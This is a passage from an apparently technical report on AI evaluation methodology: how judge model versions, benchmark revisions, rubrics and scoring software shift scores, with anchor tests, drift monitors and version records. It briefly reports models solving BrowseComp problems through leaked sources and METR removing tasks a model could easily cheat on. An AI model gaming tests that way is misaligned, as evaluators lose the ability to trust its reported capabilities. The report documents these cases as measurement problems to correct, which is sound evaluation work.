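The change in Gemma's order was probably an improvement. The new version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer might reasonably want to use the new Gemma as a judge, but couldn't compare its scores with the old version's.

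The new Mistral gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score, so only about 21 got a different one. The top 30% has 90 places, so the tie-breaking rule fills at least 69 of them. Choosing at random would change about 70% of the selection, so the 59% turnover in the table isn't far from random. That figure is also unstable, since a later comparison in the same paper puts the turnover for all three pairs between 34% and 52%, perhaps because it handles ties differently.

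Mistral 3.2 could still tell proposals apart. It wrote a specific justification for each one and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but it gave nearly all of them the same score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of its anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version.

The failure didn't extend to code review either. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with a planted bug, Mistral 3.2 separated good code from bad almost as well as its predecessor, though it was much more lenient. A judge that passes a check with one rubric and one kind of answer may fail with a different rubric or kind of answer.

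Giving both versions the same background information did not make them agree. Sheets of neutral facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. Lists of a proposal's actual defects seemed to help with Qwen, but a planned repeat with Mistral found no benefit. The repeat was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

### The same-version noise floor

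Some of the reordering would have happened without a new version, because a judge seldom gives exactly the same scores twice. To measure this, Zhang and Yang ran each judge on the proposals a second time. They compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when both runs put every pair in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Pair | Old version, run twice | New version, run twice | Old against new |
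|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

In all three pairs, the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself when rerun, so switching versions changed the order. The change was modest for Qwen, where rerunning the same version changed 24% to 29% of the top 30% and switching versions added about 12 percentage points. For Gemma, switching added about 35 points.

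Mistral 3.1 was already a poor instrument, since running it a second time changed 38% of the top 30%. An evaluator who measured only the new version's faults might have gone back to Mistral 3.1 with too much confidence.

### Why one formula can't restore individual scores

Zhang and Yang tested whether a single formula could convert old scores to a new judge's scale. They fitted a straight line to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction, and for Gemma, it increased the gap from 0.06 to 0.74.

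Gemma's failure came partly from the anchors, because the old version had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to fix the slope of a line. When the researchers fitted the line to 80 ordinary proposals instead, the new line typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap, but it still met the two-thirds target for Gemma in only 23% of attempts.

Restoring individual scores was much harder. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the individual gaps by only 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. The Qwen result is weak evidence against conversion, because Qwen's gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 between repeated runs, so they were mostly noise, which no formula can predict. Gemma's gaps had a correlation of 0.81, so they were real differences between the versions that the old score couldn't predict.

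### A test before the new judge goes into use

Zhang and Yang propose that evaluators score an anchor set with both the old and new judges before relying on the new one. Running each judge twice on 48 anchors takes 192 calls. Evaluators then check for three problems in order.

1. **Resolution.** If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations, withhold the new judge.
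2. **Order.** If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself, rescore the old answers with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
3. **Origin.** If the versions put more than 10% of anchors on different sides of the pass mark, calibrate the new scores against the old ones.

The order of the checks matters because calibration can make a useless judge look reliable. Adding a constant to Mistral 3.2's scores would match its average to the old version's, but 93% of proposals would still be tied.

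The anchor set needs answers that the evaluator already knows to be good or bad. With eight anchors picked at random, the researchers couldn't calculate the gap between sound and flawed proposals in 62% of trials. For healthy judges, about 24 anchors were enough if the set included fixed numbers of sound and flawed proposals. Checking for identical scores is also essential, because the gap alone would have caught Mistral's collapse in only about half of resampled anchor sets.

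### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 under the test

The researchers later applied the test to two dated versions of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, running each three times. The average anchor score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations, so this time the newer judge was stricter.

| Check | Result | Problem if | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 3.11 | below 0.30 | None |
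| Anchors sharing one score | under half | over half | None |
| Agreement in order | 0.85 between versions; 0.89 and 0.92 within them | below both | Rescore |
| Disagreement at the pass mark of 6 | 12.5% | above 10% | Calibrate |

The paper doesn't report the largest share of anchors with the same score for this pair, but it must be below half, given the number of ties. If half of the 48 anchors had shared a score, they alone would have produced ties in 24% of all pairs of anchors, and only 17.6% were tied.

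If the evaluator takes the problems in order, the test stops at the second, and the recommendation is to rescore. Zhang and Yang instead conclude that the evaluator should calibrate, because the rule they fixed in advance for this pair used only the gap and the disagreement at the pass mark. With 48 anchors, chance might explain the small difference between 0.85 and 0.89.

A larger run suggests that the versions do rank proposals differently. On 220 other proposals, agreement between the versions was 0.66, compared with 0.82 between repeated scorings by GPT-5.5. The versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of these proposals, and calibration reduced that to 19%. Calibration may therefore be enough for reporting only averages, but rescoring is safer if decisions depend on individual scores.

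The check on order is probably too strict as written. All four pairs with a measured noise floor failed it, so no evaluator would have reached the calibration step. The check would be more useful if a pair failed only when agreement dropped by more than chance could explain.

There are other reasons to treat the thresholds as provisional. Zhang and Yang formalised them after seeing results from the three open-weight pairs, and have since tried them on only two new pairs. The second was a move from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model, which was more lenient by 0.42 standard deviations. Apart from the code review, all the evidence comes from research proposals. Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. Their estimate was too high for Gemma and too low for GPT-5.5, whose shift was 0.73 standard deviations on the larger set.

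Switching to a judge from another family is usually more disruptive. Across twelve such switches on the same proposals, 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

### Judges with equal accuracy can still disagree

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked whether a replacement judge is right more often than the one it replaces. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On three of their four datasets, the judge picked the better of two answers.

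Only 2 of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a clear gain in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest model, which is no better than chance, to 62% for the next. From one MiniMax release to the next, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

This doesn't make the MiniMax releases interchangeable. The statistical test compares how many verdicts went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. If 100 verdicts in 1,000 improve and another 100 get worse, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the verdicts have changed. The test also can't show how severe a judge is, because the judge only chooses between two answers and gives no marks. Zhang and Yang's anchor test is better suited to comparing old and new scores.

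Yang and colleagues found that a different judge came first on each of the three datasets, which is further evidence that evaluators should test a judge on their own kind of material. Better judges were also less affected by the order of the two answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

The software around a judge can also change the scores. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated each pair of answers, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But whenever the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not save the original replies. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

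### Dated snapshots and changeable names

An evaluator can test a replacement only after learning about it. Many judges run on a provider's servers, and the provider may change the model behind a name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records such a change to `chat-latest` in August 2026. In May, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it.

A snapshot avoids this problem by tying the name to one version. For example, OpenAI's model list includes both `gpt-4o` and the dated `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. The thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes the company's reason for offering dated versions in 2023: a new model may do worse on some tasks even when most measures improve.

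Providers eventually withdraw snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that on 8 May 2026 the company announced it would shut down two chat models on 10 August. Evaluators have to run the old and new judges on the same anchors before such a shutdown, because afterwards they can't measure the old judge's noise or have it score anything new.

A model's behaviour can change even if its name doesn't, because the provider can change the hardware or software that runs it. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

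### Probes for unannounced changes

The cheapest way to watch a hosted model is to send it the same short input repeatedly and look for a change in the output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first words. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared the averages of successive 24-hour periods.

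In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. Most were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. None of the suspected changes was at OpenAI, but with 6.9 years of combined observation there, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per model per year.

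Nobody confirmed the 37 changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs the provider to reveal probabilities, which was the case for only 23% of the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

The later study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses only the text of the output. With randomness turned down to its minimum, most inputs always produce the same first word, but a few leave the model almost evenly split between two words. A tiny change in the model usually breaks such a tie. The method has three steps:

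1. Send many very short inputs three times each, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to establish the normal mix of answers.
3. Send each one three times a day, and look for a lasting change in the mix.

If an unchanged model is evenly split between two words, it will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. This will happen on all five inputs at once in only about one in a thousand checks. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were redirected to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

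A provider could also send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by checking whether individual responses are too unlikely to have come from the named model. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitution that affected 10% of 200 requests. The evaluator has to calculate the likelihoods on a local copy of the model, which rules out models with secret weights.

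These probes can warn that a judge has changed, but a change in the first word after "x" may have no effect on its marks. To learn whether the marks have moved, the evaluator needs to rescore anchors. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli found that 20 re-scored essays were enough to catch four of five version shifts. A standard approximation for the number needed is

anchors needed = 8 × (standard deviation of the score changes / smallest shift that matters)²

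which gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If individual candour scores typically change by 1 point between versions and the developer cares about an average shift of half a point, the test needs 32 anchors.

### Separating a changed judge from a changed product

Many companies use a model judge to continuously monitor a product such as a customer-service chatbot. When the scores fall, the company needs to know whether the chatbot has become worse or the judge stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two by mixing anchors into the monitoring, which are old answers that people have already marked. A change in the chatbot can't affect the judge's scores on the anchors, so if those scores move, the judge has changed.

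In Li's main set-up, a cheap judge scores every new answer and a stronger judge scores 30% of them. After every fifth answer, the stronger judge also rescores one of 200 human-marked anchors, chosen at random. The software compares this score with the human mark and checks whether the gap differs from the average gap at the start.

Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise one each time it is run. When Li ran an ordinary test after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

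Li's solution treats the evidence as a series of bets. The software starts with one imaginary pound and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each anchor,

new total = old total × (1 + stake × (current gap − starting gap))

where the gap is (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, with both scores between 0 and 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair and the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that a fair bet ever turns £1 into £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long it continues.

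Five criteria with a bet in each direction make ten bets, so if we raise the alarm when any of them reaches £100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.1 on every anchor, the gap rises by 0.05. With a stake of 1, the total then grows by 5% with each anchor and passes £100 after 95 anchors.

A similar set of bets watches for falling scores on the chatbot's new answers. Li's rule combines the two alarms using a waiting period, such as 300 answers:

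- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within the waiting period after the product alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the product alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet throughout the waiting period, the verdict is that the product has changed.

If only the product has changed, the rule will wrongly attribute the change to the judge at most 10% of the time. There is no fixed limit on how often it will mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product, because a stricter judge also lowers the scores on new answers, and this may trigger the product alarm long before the anchor alarm.

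### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the rule in simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with the change after answer 300. The answers came from two datasets, one of AI assistant responses and one of summaries. The table shows the results for a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, and for a prompt that told the original judge to be stricter.

| Change | Result | Assistant responses | Summaries |
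|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | Judge change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 50 | Product wrongly blamed | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 300 | Product wrongly blamed | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Li's rule never raised a product alarm when the judge was switched to the more lenient model. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers scores, and the rule did well on it with the longer waiting period.

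In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. Li counts a verdict against the judge as correct in those runs. The verdict is correct about the judge, but a company that stopped investigating there would miss the fault in its product. The company should recalibrate the judge and then check the product again.

The monitor was much less reliable with a small anchor set. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the more lenient model in only 7% of runs. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, this smaller set-up attributed the change in scores to the product instead of the judge in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and the anchors account for less than a third of that cost.

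The results come from only two real judge changes, each simulated many times with the same stored scores. Because the scores were stored, the starting gap was known exactly. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, so an evaluator should average several runs to set the starting gap. Otherwise, a small error in it could eventually trigger a false alarm.

Li's bets track only the average gap on each criterion, so they detect a moved origin well but could miss the other two failures. Gemma's scores fell on weak proposals and rose on strong ones, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. The evaluator could run separate bets for good and bad anchors, but this would double the number of bets and raise the alarm threshold from £100 to £200. Each bet would also use only half as many anchors, so the alarm would take longer to sound. Checking the stored anchor scores for ties and changes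 in order every few weeks would require no new scoring.

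## Recording versions of tests, rubrics and scoring rules

A judge is one part of an instrument, and changes to the other parts can also change a score. To trace these changes, evaluators need a *version record*, a short document stored with each result that identifies everything used to produce it.

### What identifies a result

The record needs ten entries, because each of these parts can change while the others stay the same:

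- *Item set*, including any items the evaluator left out. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes. A model that solves 70% of the 477 could have scored anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set.
- *Answer key*. A correction changes the marks on answers that are already in storage.
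- *Prompts*, meaning the instructions and any worked examples.
- *Tools and agent software*. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks about old US Treasury documents, Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when it had to read the pages as images. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1% with the text already extracted. Both figures appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the report that the company published with that model.
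- *Model snapshot, provider and settings*, such as temperature, reasoning effort and the limit on answer length.
- *Judge snapshot*, with the judge's own prompt and settings.
- *Rubric text*, word for word.
- *Score parsing*, the rule that finds the answer in a model's reply. On BenchCAD, where models write code for 3D parts, Anthropic marks the last block of code in a reply, while the original program marks the first. A model that writes a faulty draft and then corrects it gets credit only under Anthropic's rule.
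- *Aggregation rule*, which combines the marks and decides what to do with failed runs. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the public leaderboard counts runs that produced nothing as failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 such runs out of 324, which explains most of the gap between its 76.2% there and its 79.9% in Anthropic's test.
- *Human-baseline version*. The physicians' 43.7 on HealthBench Professional came from OpenAI's test, with GPT-5.4 as judge. Anthropic reports 62.1 for Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, so part of that 18-point gap may come from the judges. A baseline can also change while the items stay the same, as it did for ARC-AGI-3.

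### How much the configuration matters

GPQA Diamond has a simple format, with 198 difficult science questions and four options for each, but the four popular programs that Epoch AI compared use four different prompts and three different default temperatures. When Epoch AI varied these settings for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

That range spans only about 12 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same program. The result therefore does little to show that the prompt or temperature matters here, but it is good evidence that a six-point gap between two models may be due to chance. The record should include the number of runs as well as the settings.

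Agent software has a much clearer effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives the model its tools and instructions moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The best score on that benchmark rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's second audit. A developer who changed both the model and the agent software could easily mistake the software's effect for several months of progress.

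Many companies host open-weight models, and some do it badly. Epoch AI found providers that cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but the provider rejects a tenth of the requests, counting those requests as wrong answers lowers the score to 72%. Epoch AI counted such errors as failures in this experiment to show their effect, but it normally clears them before publishing a score.

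A record of what the evaluator requested can also differ from what actually ran. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI sent through OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The evaluator can catch such faults by recording the number of errors and the average length of the answers. If high-effort answers aren't longer than low-effort ones, the setting probably had no effect.

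### Which changes break comparability

Three questions, in this order, are enough to classify most changes:

1. Can the change affect anything that the model reads, the judge reads or the scoring program uses? If not, it is cosmetic. Log it and keep the version number.
2. Is it likely to change the score of some answers, or the answers themselves? If so, it breaks comparability. Raise the first part of the version number, for example from 1.2 to 2.0.
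3. If the effect is unclear, run the old and new versions on the same anchors. If the difference is no larger than the noise between two runs of the old version, and the check was large enough to detect a shift that matters, raise only the second part, from 1.2 to 1.3. Otherwise treat the change as breaking.

An evaluator who keeps the models' full answers can often avoid repeating the whole test after a breaking change. If the answer key or rubric changes, the evaluator can re-mark the stored answers, and if only the aggregation rule changes, they can recalculate the scores from the existing marks. A new prompt still requires new answers from every model.

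Correcting an answer key makes old and new scores incomparable, even if the correction affects only two items in a hundred. Suppose two models both score 70% under the old key. The model that answered the two faulty items correctly rises to 72%, while the one that matched the faulty key falls to 68%. No constant can therefore convert the old scores into the new ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sensibly lists the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks.

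A reworded criterion needs to be checked because rewording a rubric can change which judges score harshly. This happened with one of the two rubrics in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

Scores from a new judge are not comparable with earlier scores unless the anchor test shows otherwise. Anthropic replaced the judge on DRACO, a test of research reports, because the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. It warned that its scores were not directly comparable with those in the original paper, which had found that the choice of judge could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems.

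Fixing a typo can belong to any of the three classes of change. The fix is cosmetic in a README file, but in a test question it needs a check unless the meaning has clearly changed. BenchCAD's original prompt had a typo that swapped all four camera positions in the pictures of each part. Fixing it gave models different information about the object, so scores from before and after the fix are not safely comparable.

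Correcting a benchmark's name can matter to readers even when no score changes. The changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Anthropic changed "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. Before that edit, a reader could have compared the score with results from a different version of the benchmark.

### Two written policies

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tests for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute. Under its *Task Versioning* policy, every test has a version such as 3-A. The number increases when a change could make results non-comparable, and the letter advances when a change could break the commands used to run the test. Changes that increase the number include bug fixes that affect results and changes to the data, prompts or scoring.

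The policy in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used program for running benchmarks, is much shorter. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* tells contributors to raise the version for any breaking change and document the change in the test's README, but the versioning rule doesn't define "breaking". An older README, *lm evaluation harness*, explains that version numbers let readers tell which scores came from a faulty version if somebody later fixes a bug. It also asks people to report the version with their results.

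Inspect Evals has the better policy for comparing scores because two contributors are more likely to treat the same change the same way. Its separate letter also prevents false alarms about comparability. If a contributor only renames a setting, the version goes from 3-A to 3-B, and the unchanged 3 means that old scores remain comparable.

Neither version number identifies a result by itself. The lm-evaluation-harness document *Your First Task* explains that users can choose a different prompt format when they start a run, without editing the test's configuration. Two people can therefore report the same test version after using different prompts. The sample configurations also name a dataset on the Hugging Face website without giving its revision, so the items could change while the test version stays the same.

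Inspect Evals has a version number for the whole package, separate from those of its tests. Under its *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a scoring fix counts as a "patch", the smallest kind of package update, even though the fix may make one test's new scores no longer comparable with its old ones. A reader who sees only the package number might think that nothing important has changed, so the record should include both the package version and the test version.

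Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, as an example of the policy. In February 2026 the test moved from version 3-A to 4-B, partly because the time limit for each sample rose to six minutes. In the guide's illustrative numbers, GPT-4o makes valid submissions 90.9% of the time on version 3, and GPT-5 does so 95.5% of the time on version 4. Some of that gain could come from the extra time.

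The evaluator can either run GPT-4o again on version 4 or run GPT-5 on version 3. In the guide's example, the gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.5 or 3.1, and all three gaps are within the noise. Re-running old models is usually better if the new version fixes real faults, while freezing the old version takes fewer runs when there are many old models and only one new one. If the old models are no longer available and the new version is clearly better, the evaluator can only estimate statistically how scores on the two versions correspond.

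### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and updated 53, so only 102 of the resulting 228 tasks were unchanged. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long people take, and 13 both. METR made most of the removals and updates because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat.

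For version 1.1, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one under version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their agent software, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. For two models that were about to become unavailable, METR ran the new tasks on the old software, so the version 1.1 estimates come from two software set-ups.

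Changing tasks and software together makes it hard to tell which change moved a score. METR therefore ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
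| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise explain most of the changes in its estimates, and that the software had a relatively small effect. The o3 results support this, since the new tasks raised o3's horizon with either software. The GPT-4o results are less clear, because changing only the tasks or only the software lowered its horizon by about a third. All these estimates have wide intervals, but METR also compared scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

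The new version lowered the horizons of two older GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, horizons would grow 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, which may explain part of the difference.

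The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is only limited reassurance because METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The new long-run trend reuses the old estimates for those models.

METR also notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. As METR partly acknowledges, this is a weak test of comparability, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions have many tasks in common. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which slightly changes what a time horizon measures. By the rule above, the new version should have been numbered 2.0 instead of 1.1.

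On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its analysis. It estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer:

log(success rate / failure rate) = slope × log(time horizon / task length)

The software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its horizon is 4 × 4 = 16 hours, while with a slope of 0.9 it is 4 × 4^(1/0.9), or 18.7 hours. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

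METR recorded the correction in a dated log but kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1". A horizon from February and one from April can therefore share a version label but come from different calculations. Anyone who quotes a horizon should give its date too.

The analysis should have its own version number because results near the top of the scale depend heavily on it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours after the correction. Excluding publicly available tasks would lower it to about 7 hours, and fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

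In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed version 1.1 as current. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that version's tasks. It has said it is working on a harder set, which will probably create another break in the series.

### Version notes in developers' reports

System cards usually compare a new model with older ones, so a changed test can mislead readers unless the developer re-runs the older models on it. Anthropic did this for OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 tasks on a live computer. The benchmark's makers released revised tasks in August 2026, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on them with the same further fixes. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, Opus 5 completed 39.6% and Fable 5 completed 36.1%. Anthropic states that these results supersede the figures in the Opus 5 card.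 Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by only about two tasks, so comparing Fable 5.1's score with Opus 5's old one could have misled readers.

The same card gives less information about Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model judge marks legal documents. Anthropic had updated its grading software to display tracked changes correctly and to recover when output reached the length limit. It disclosed the update but did not estimate the effect on scores, so readers can't tell how much of any gain over an earlier card's figure comes from the update.

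Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how a small correction can create an inconsistency. In March, better detection of cheating revealed more cases in which the model had solved problems on BrowseComp, a web-search test, in unintended ways. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked nine such answers wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. For the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaked sources and reran 11 problems. The model still answered five correctly, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

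Both corrections are reasonable, but only the multi-agent system got a second try. If the single agent had also solved about four of its nine problems on a second try, its score would have been about 0.3 points higher. That would hardly affect an eight-point gap, but it could reverse a close ranking. A strength of Anthropic's changelog is that it includes enough detail for a reader to make this calculation.

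According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), policies, graders and datasets change over time, so safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones unless they appear in the new table. The older models' scores in that table come from the latest versions of those models, so both the test and the model may have changed since the earlier card. Readers can therefore compare models within the new table, but they can't use successive cards to track one model's safety over time.

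### A specimen record

For the candour test's new model, which scored 5.0 with the replacement judge, the record might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 5.0 out of 10; candour test 2.0; 2 December 2026 |
| Item set | 30 questions, file `items-v1`, hash `9f3c21`; none left out |
| Answer key | None; the rubric sets the standard |
| Prompts | `prompt-v1`, hash `b07e44`; no worked examples |
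| Tools and agent software | No tools; test runner 1.8 |
| Model, provider and settings | `model-b-2026-11-18`; developer's own service; temperature 1; high reasoning effort; limit of 8,000 tokens; 0 errors in 90 requests |
| Judge | `judge-y-2026-10-02`; temperature 0; `judge-prompt-v1` |
| Rubric | `rubric-v1`, hash `51d8aa` |
| Score parsing | Whole number after "Score:"; a person marks any answer whose score the software can't read |
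| Aggregation | Average of three answers per question, then of all questions; refusals score 0 |
| Human baseline | 20 careful professionals, answers from June 2026; the new judge's average is 5.4 |

The changelog entry explains why the version number rose and what the developer did about older results:

> **Candour test 2.0, 2 December 2026 (breaking change).** `judge-y-2026-10-02` replaces `judge-x-2026-03-10`, which the provider is about to withdraw. Both judges marked the same 60 anchors twice. The average score was 4.2 with the old judge and 5.1 with the new one, and the judges agreed with each other on the order of the anchors about as well as each agreed with itself. We re-marked stored answers with the new judge, which raised the previous model's score from 4.0 to 4.8 and the human baseline from 4.5 to 5.4. The correction added to human scores is now 0.9 points instead of 1.8. Scores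 from version 2.0 should not be compared with the original scores from version 1.

With the same judge for both models, the new model's lead over the previous one is 0.2 points instead of a full point.

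## Linking scores from old and new versions

The developer of the candour test could compare its two models because only the judge had changed, and the new judge could mark the stored answers. If the developer had also replaced half the questions, the old model would have no answers to the new ones. An evaluator in that position has four choices.

| Choice | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run every old model on the new version | One full run per model | The old snapshots are still available |
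| Run some models on both versions | Two runs for each of those models | The other models' scores would change in the same way |
| Keep some items in both versions | No extra runs, but the shared items must stay secret and unchanged | The shared items work the same way for old and new models |
| Start a new series | None, but the old trend ends | Nobody needs to compare scores across the break |

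Re-running everything gives the most direct comparison. The second and third choices require *linking*, which means estimating how scores on one version correspond to scores on another. Educational testers have done this for about a century. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves *equating* for the strongest kind of link, between forms built to the same specification that differ slightly in difficulty by accident. Equated scores are interchangeable. AI developers often make a new version harder on purpose or change what it covers, so most links between AI tests are weaker.

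Running some models on both versions works better than giving both to people, because neither fatigue nor practice affects the second score of a model that keeps no memory between runs. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) adds that every model can answer every item, which is rarely feasible with people.

Suppose eight models take both versions. They average 60 on the old one, with a standard deviation of 10, and 50 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 12. The usual linear link matches both the averages and the spreads:

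new score = 50 + (old score − 60) × 12/10

A withdrawn model with an old score of 75 gets a linked score of 68. If old and new scores correlate at 0.8, the best prediction for that model is only 50 + 15 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 64.4, because part of an unusually high score is luck or a strength specific to the old test. As with corrections to a judge's scores, the prediction is better for single scores, while the linear link suits a whole series because it matches the same pairs of scores in either direction.

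Evaluators cannot run a new version on a withdrawn model, which limits the ways to link its scores. An evaluator who learns of a shutdown in time should run the new version on the model beforehand, as METR did with two models. After a shutdown, evaluators can still use the model's stored answers to items kept in the new version, and models of similar ability can provide a link like the one above. If there are no shared items and no such models, the old score should stay in a closed series.

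### The 1986 reading assessment

In a famous case, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American pupils, failed to separate the effects of a changed test from changes in the test-takers. Its 1986 results showed a steep fall in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's staff did not believe the fall because reading scores for 13-year-olds and scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither state officials nor the publishers of other tests had seen a similar fall.

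Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in procedure, or estimate the effect of such changes from the existing data. An independent panel thought these changes were the most likely cause of the anomaly. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 test and asked more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils had also widened, so adding one constant to every score would not have corrected the results.

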